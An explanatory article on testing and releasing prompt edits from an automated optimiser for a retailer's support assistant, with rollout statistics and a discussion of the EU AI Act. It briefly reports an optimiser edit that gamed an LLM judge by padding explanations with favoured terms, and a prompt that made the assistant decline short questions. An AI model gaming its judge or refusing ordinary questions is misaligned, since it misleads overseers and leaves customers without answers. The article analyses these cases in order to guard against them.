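Wahi reports no comparison run without the gates, so the record doesn't show whether they led to better prompts. A companion paper is supposed to compare the system with a control optimiser. The record also omits how many edits the reviewer rejected, so we can't tell whether that gate was worth having. No gate rejected anything in the 100-case run, which provided the best evidence of real improvement.

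### Are the gates deterministic?

Wahi calls the gates deterministic, apart from the model reviewer, meaning that code and settings fix their behaviour. This is true of the first gate, which counts edits and checks formats. The last gate also follows a fixed rule. If R is the pass rate, the coordinator keeps an edit when

R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt)

The rule is deterministic, but the number it depends on can vary because it comes at least partly from an LLM judge on most suites. On the two contract suites with free-text answers, 147 cases in all, the judge decides which cases pass. On most of the other suites, software scores part of each answer and a judge scores the explanation.

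The edit that filled explanations with terms the judge scored highly needed no tools, kept the output format and raised the pass rate, so only the reviewer could have stopped it. But the reviewer was a language model from the same family as the judge, so an edit that got past the judge could easily get past the reviewer too.

The rule also keeps edits that leave the score unchanged. An edit that breaks 2 percent of answers and fixes none has a 67 percent chance of leaving the score on a 20-case test unchanged, and the coordinator will then keep it. With 100 cases, the chance is 13 percent. Requiring a higher score would reject all edits that only break answers, but on 20 cases it would also reject 67 percent of edits that fix 2 percent of answers and break none.

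Wahi's framework paper points out that one permitted edit can replace a large block of text, and that limiting the edits in each round doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. The retailer should therefore compare each new prompt with both the previous draft and the last version it released to customers. It can also include tests that software scores without a judge, such as whether the answer contains "14 days".

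### One change from proposal to release

Suppose the retailer's optimiser proposes adding this line to the prompt: "State only what the help pages say, and if you are not certain, refer the customer to the page." The line passes the mechanical checks, and the reviewer approves it.

Before running the tests, the team writes down what the edit must achieve. The same judge then scores both prompts on the same 500 questions, all of which can be answered from the help pages.

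| Measure | Old prompt | New prompt | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.86 | 0.90 | At least 2 points higher | Pass |
| Expected facts in the answer | 84% | 83% | At most 2 points lower | Pass |
| Refusals | 4.0% | 5.6% | At most 2 points higher | Pass |
| Average length | 60 words | 42 words | People compare the answers if it changes by more than 20% | Comparison needed |

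If the team had set the limits after seeing the four-point gain in faithfulness, it might have accepted almost any rise in refusals. The measured rise is only eight questions, so the true rise could easily exceed the limit.

The shorter answers trigger a human comparison, in which reviewers read 200 pairs without knowing which prompt produced which answer. They prefer the new answer in 46 pairs, the old one in 34, and neither in 120. The new prompt passes because it was required to win at least as often as it lost. The sample rules out a large loss of quality but not a small one, since the 95 percent interval for the new prompt's net lead runs from −3 to +15 percentage points.

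The retailer then gives the new prompt to 5 percent of its customers, chosen at random. It serves 20,000 customers a week, and 10 percent of those on the old prompt have to contact it again within a day. The team will compare the two groups once a week for four weeks and stop if the new group's rate of repeat contacts is higher by more than

2.24 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/n + 1/m))

Here n and m are the numbers of customers who have received the new and old prompts. The factor 2.24 gives each check about a 1.25 percent chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm across all four checks is at most about 5 percent.

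| Customers on the new prompt | Stop if repeat contacts are higher by more than | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 3,000 | 1.3 points | Not reached |
| 4,000 | 1.1 points | Not reached |

The release stops after two weeks, and software moves everyone back to the old prompt. By then, the trial has caused about 36 extra contacts. Releasing the new prompt to everyone for the same two weeks would have caused about 720.

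When the team reads the conversations, it finds that the system with the new prompt often declines to answer short questions such as "earbuds return?" The test questions were all full sentences. The team adds short ones to the test set, and any revised edit has to start again at the first gate.

A single dangerous answer during the trial, such as telling a customer to keep using a swollen battery, also stops the release at once if the old prompt answers the same question safely. Good early results don't shorten the trial. If the new prompt had lasted four weeks, the team would have moved it to 25 percent of customers and then to all of them. Even then, some harm could have gone unnoticed, because a trial of this size misses a true rise of 1 point about half the time.

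### Versions and rollback

To undo a change, the retailer has to know what was running before. So it gives the prompt, the retrieval settings, the index and the judge separate version numbers, and records all four with every answer. Suppose somebody corrected the return window from 30 days to 14 during the trial. With separate version numbers, the team can restore the old prompt without also bringing back the 30-day page.

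The retailer should save each prompt whole rather than as a list of edits, because an instruction's effect can depend on what surrounds it. Wahi describes four test cases that timed out because the agent kept trying to use tools it didn't have. An instruction to stop, placed at the end of a section, fixed two of them. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it was moved to the top and marked as taking priority. Removing one old edit could therefore change how later ones work.

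Components can also interact. Suppose the retailer has a new prompt that tells the assistant to rely on the first passage, and a new index that cuts the help pages into smaller pieces.

| Share of correct answers | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 86% | 88% |
| New prompt | 90% | 82% |

Each change helps on its own, but together they make the assistant worse, because the first passage no longer contains the whole rule. If the team releases both at once, it will see the score fall four points and might discard two good ideas. If it releases the prompt first, the next test will show that the new index doesn't suit that prompt. The team should keep the same judge throughout, or it won't know whether the answers or the scoring changed.

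*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses two systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and the other uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If an update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, the second may perform worse even though it hasn't changed, because its makers tested it with the old estimates. The retailer likewise has to test the whole assistant after changing one part.

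If the assistant stores its answers, restoring an earlier prompt doesn't remove the ones that the withdrawn prompt produced. The team must also use the answers' provenance records to find and delete these.

### The cost of waiting

Slow releases leave known faults in place longer. If 5 percent of customers ask about the return window and the help page is wrong, the retailer gives 1,000 wrong answers a week. A four-week trial of the correction on 5 percent of customers would leave about 3,800 customers with the wrong answer. The retailer should check the new text against the approved policy, run the quick tests and publish it the same day.

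The choice is harder when nobody knows whether an edit will help. Suppose a good edit prevents 100 bad answers a week, so a four-week delay costs 400. A harmful edit causes 360 extra contacts a week, as in the trial, and would run for eight weeks before anybody noticed, causing 2,880. If q is the share of harmful edits among those that reach the trial, and the trial catches all of them, it is worth the delay when

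2,880q > 400(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 12 percent, assuming a repeat contact is as bad as a bad answer. Below that, waiting would do the retailer more harm than good.

The six reversals in about 50 rounds also come to 12 percent, but the tests caught those edits before release. No published figure shows how many harmful edits get past such tests, so the retailer would have to estimate q from its own trials.

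The retailer can also shorten the trial by giving the new prompt to 20 percent of customers. After one week, 4,000 people would have tried it, and the break-even share would fall to about 3 percent. But an obvious fault would reach four times as many customers before anybody could react. The retailer could start with 5 percent for a day to catch such faults and then move to 20 percent.

A full round on Wahi's 100-case suite took 14 minutes, so there is little reason to skip the earlier gates. In an emergency, the retailer can block the assistant from answering any questions on a subject, such as swollen batteries, until a fix is ready. The block should have an expiry date, because customers can't show that an answer they never received would have been useful.

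### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act regulates feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must build these systems to prevent "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or at least make this as unlikely as they can, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. Article 15(4) doesn't prescribe particular measures or set a numerical limit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally.

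The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and set two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

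The Act covers a system in use before the date that applies to it only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

*AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, does not list answering questions about returns among its high-risk uses. The rule for high-risk uses could apply if the retailer used a similar system to sort job applications.

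It is less clear whether a system "learns" if only its prompt or documents change. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". On that reading, an optimiser that releases its own prompts would probably count as learning, even if the model's weights stay the same. A team that edits prompts by hand has a better argument that its system doesn't learn. The phrase about outputs influencing later input best fits a system that stores its own answers and retrieves them as evidence.

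The Act also gives developers a reason to plan changes in advance. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn. Schnurr explains that changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

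Schnurr's examples include a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, it has probably modified the tool substantially and would take on the legal duties of the tool's provider. It is less clear whether changing only the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page is a substantial modification, although this can also change who gets shortlisted. Schnurr includes new data sources, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, among the changes that could alter a system's risks.

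EU rules for medical devices are a more developed model. Official guidance gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, with a flowchart for telling them apart. Schnurr suggests similar lists for the AI Act. A list for a hiring tool might let an optimiser reword the tool's explanations without a new assessment, but require one before the optimiser could change the criteria for ranking applicants.
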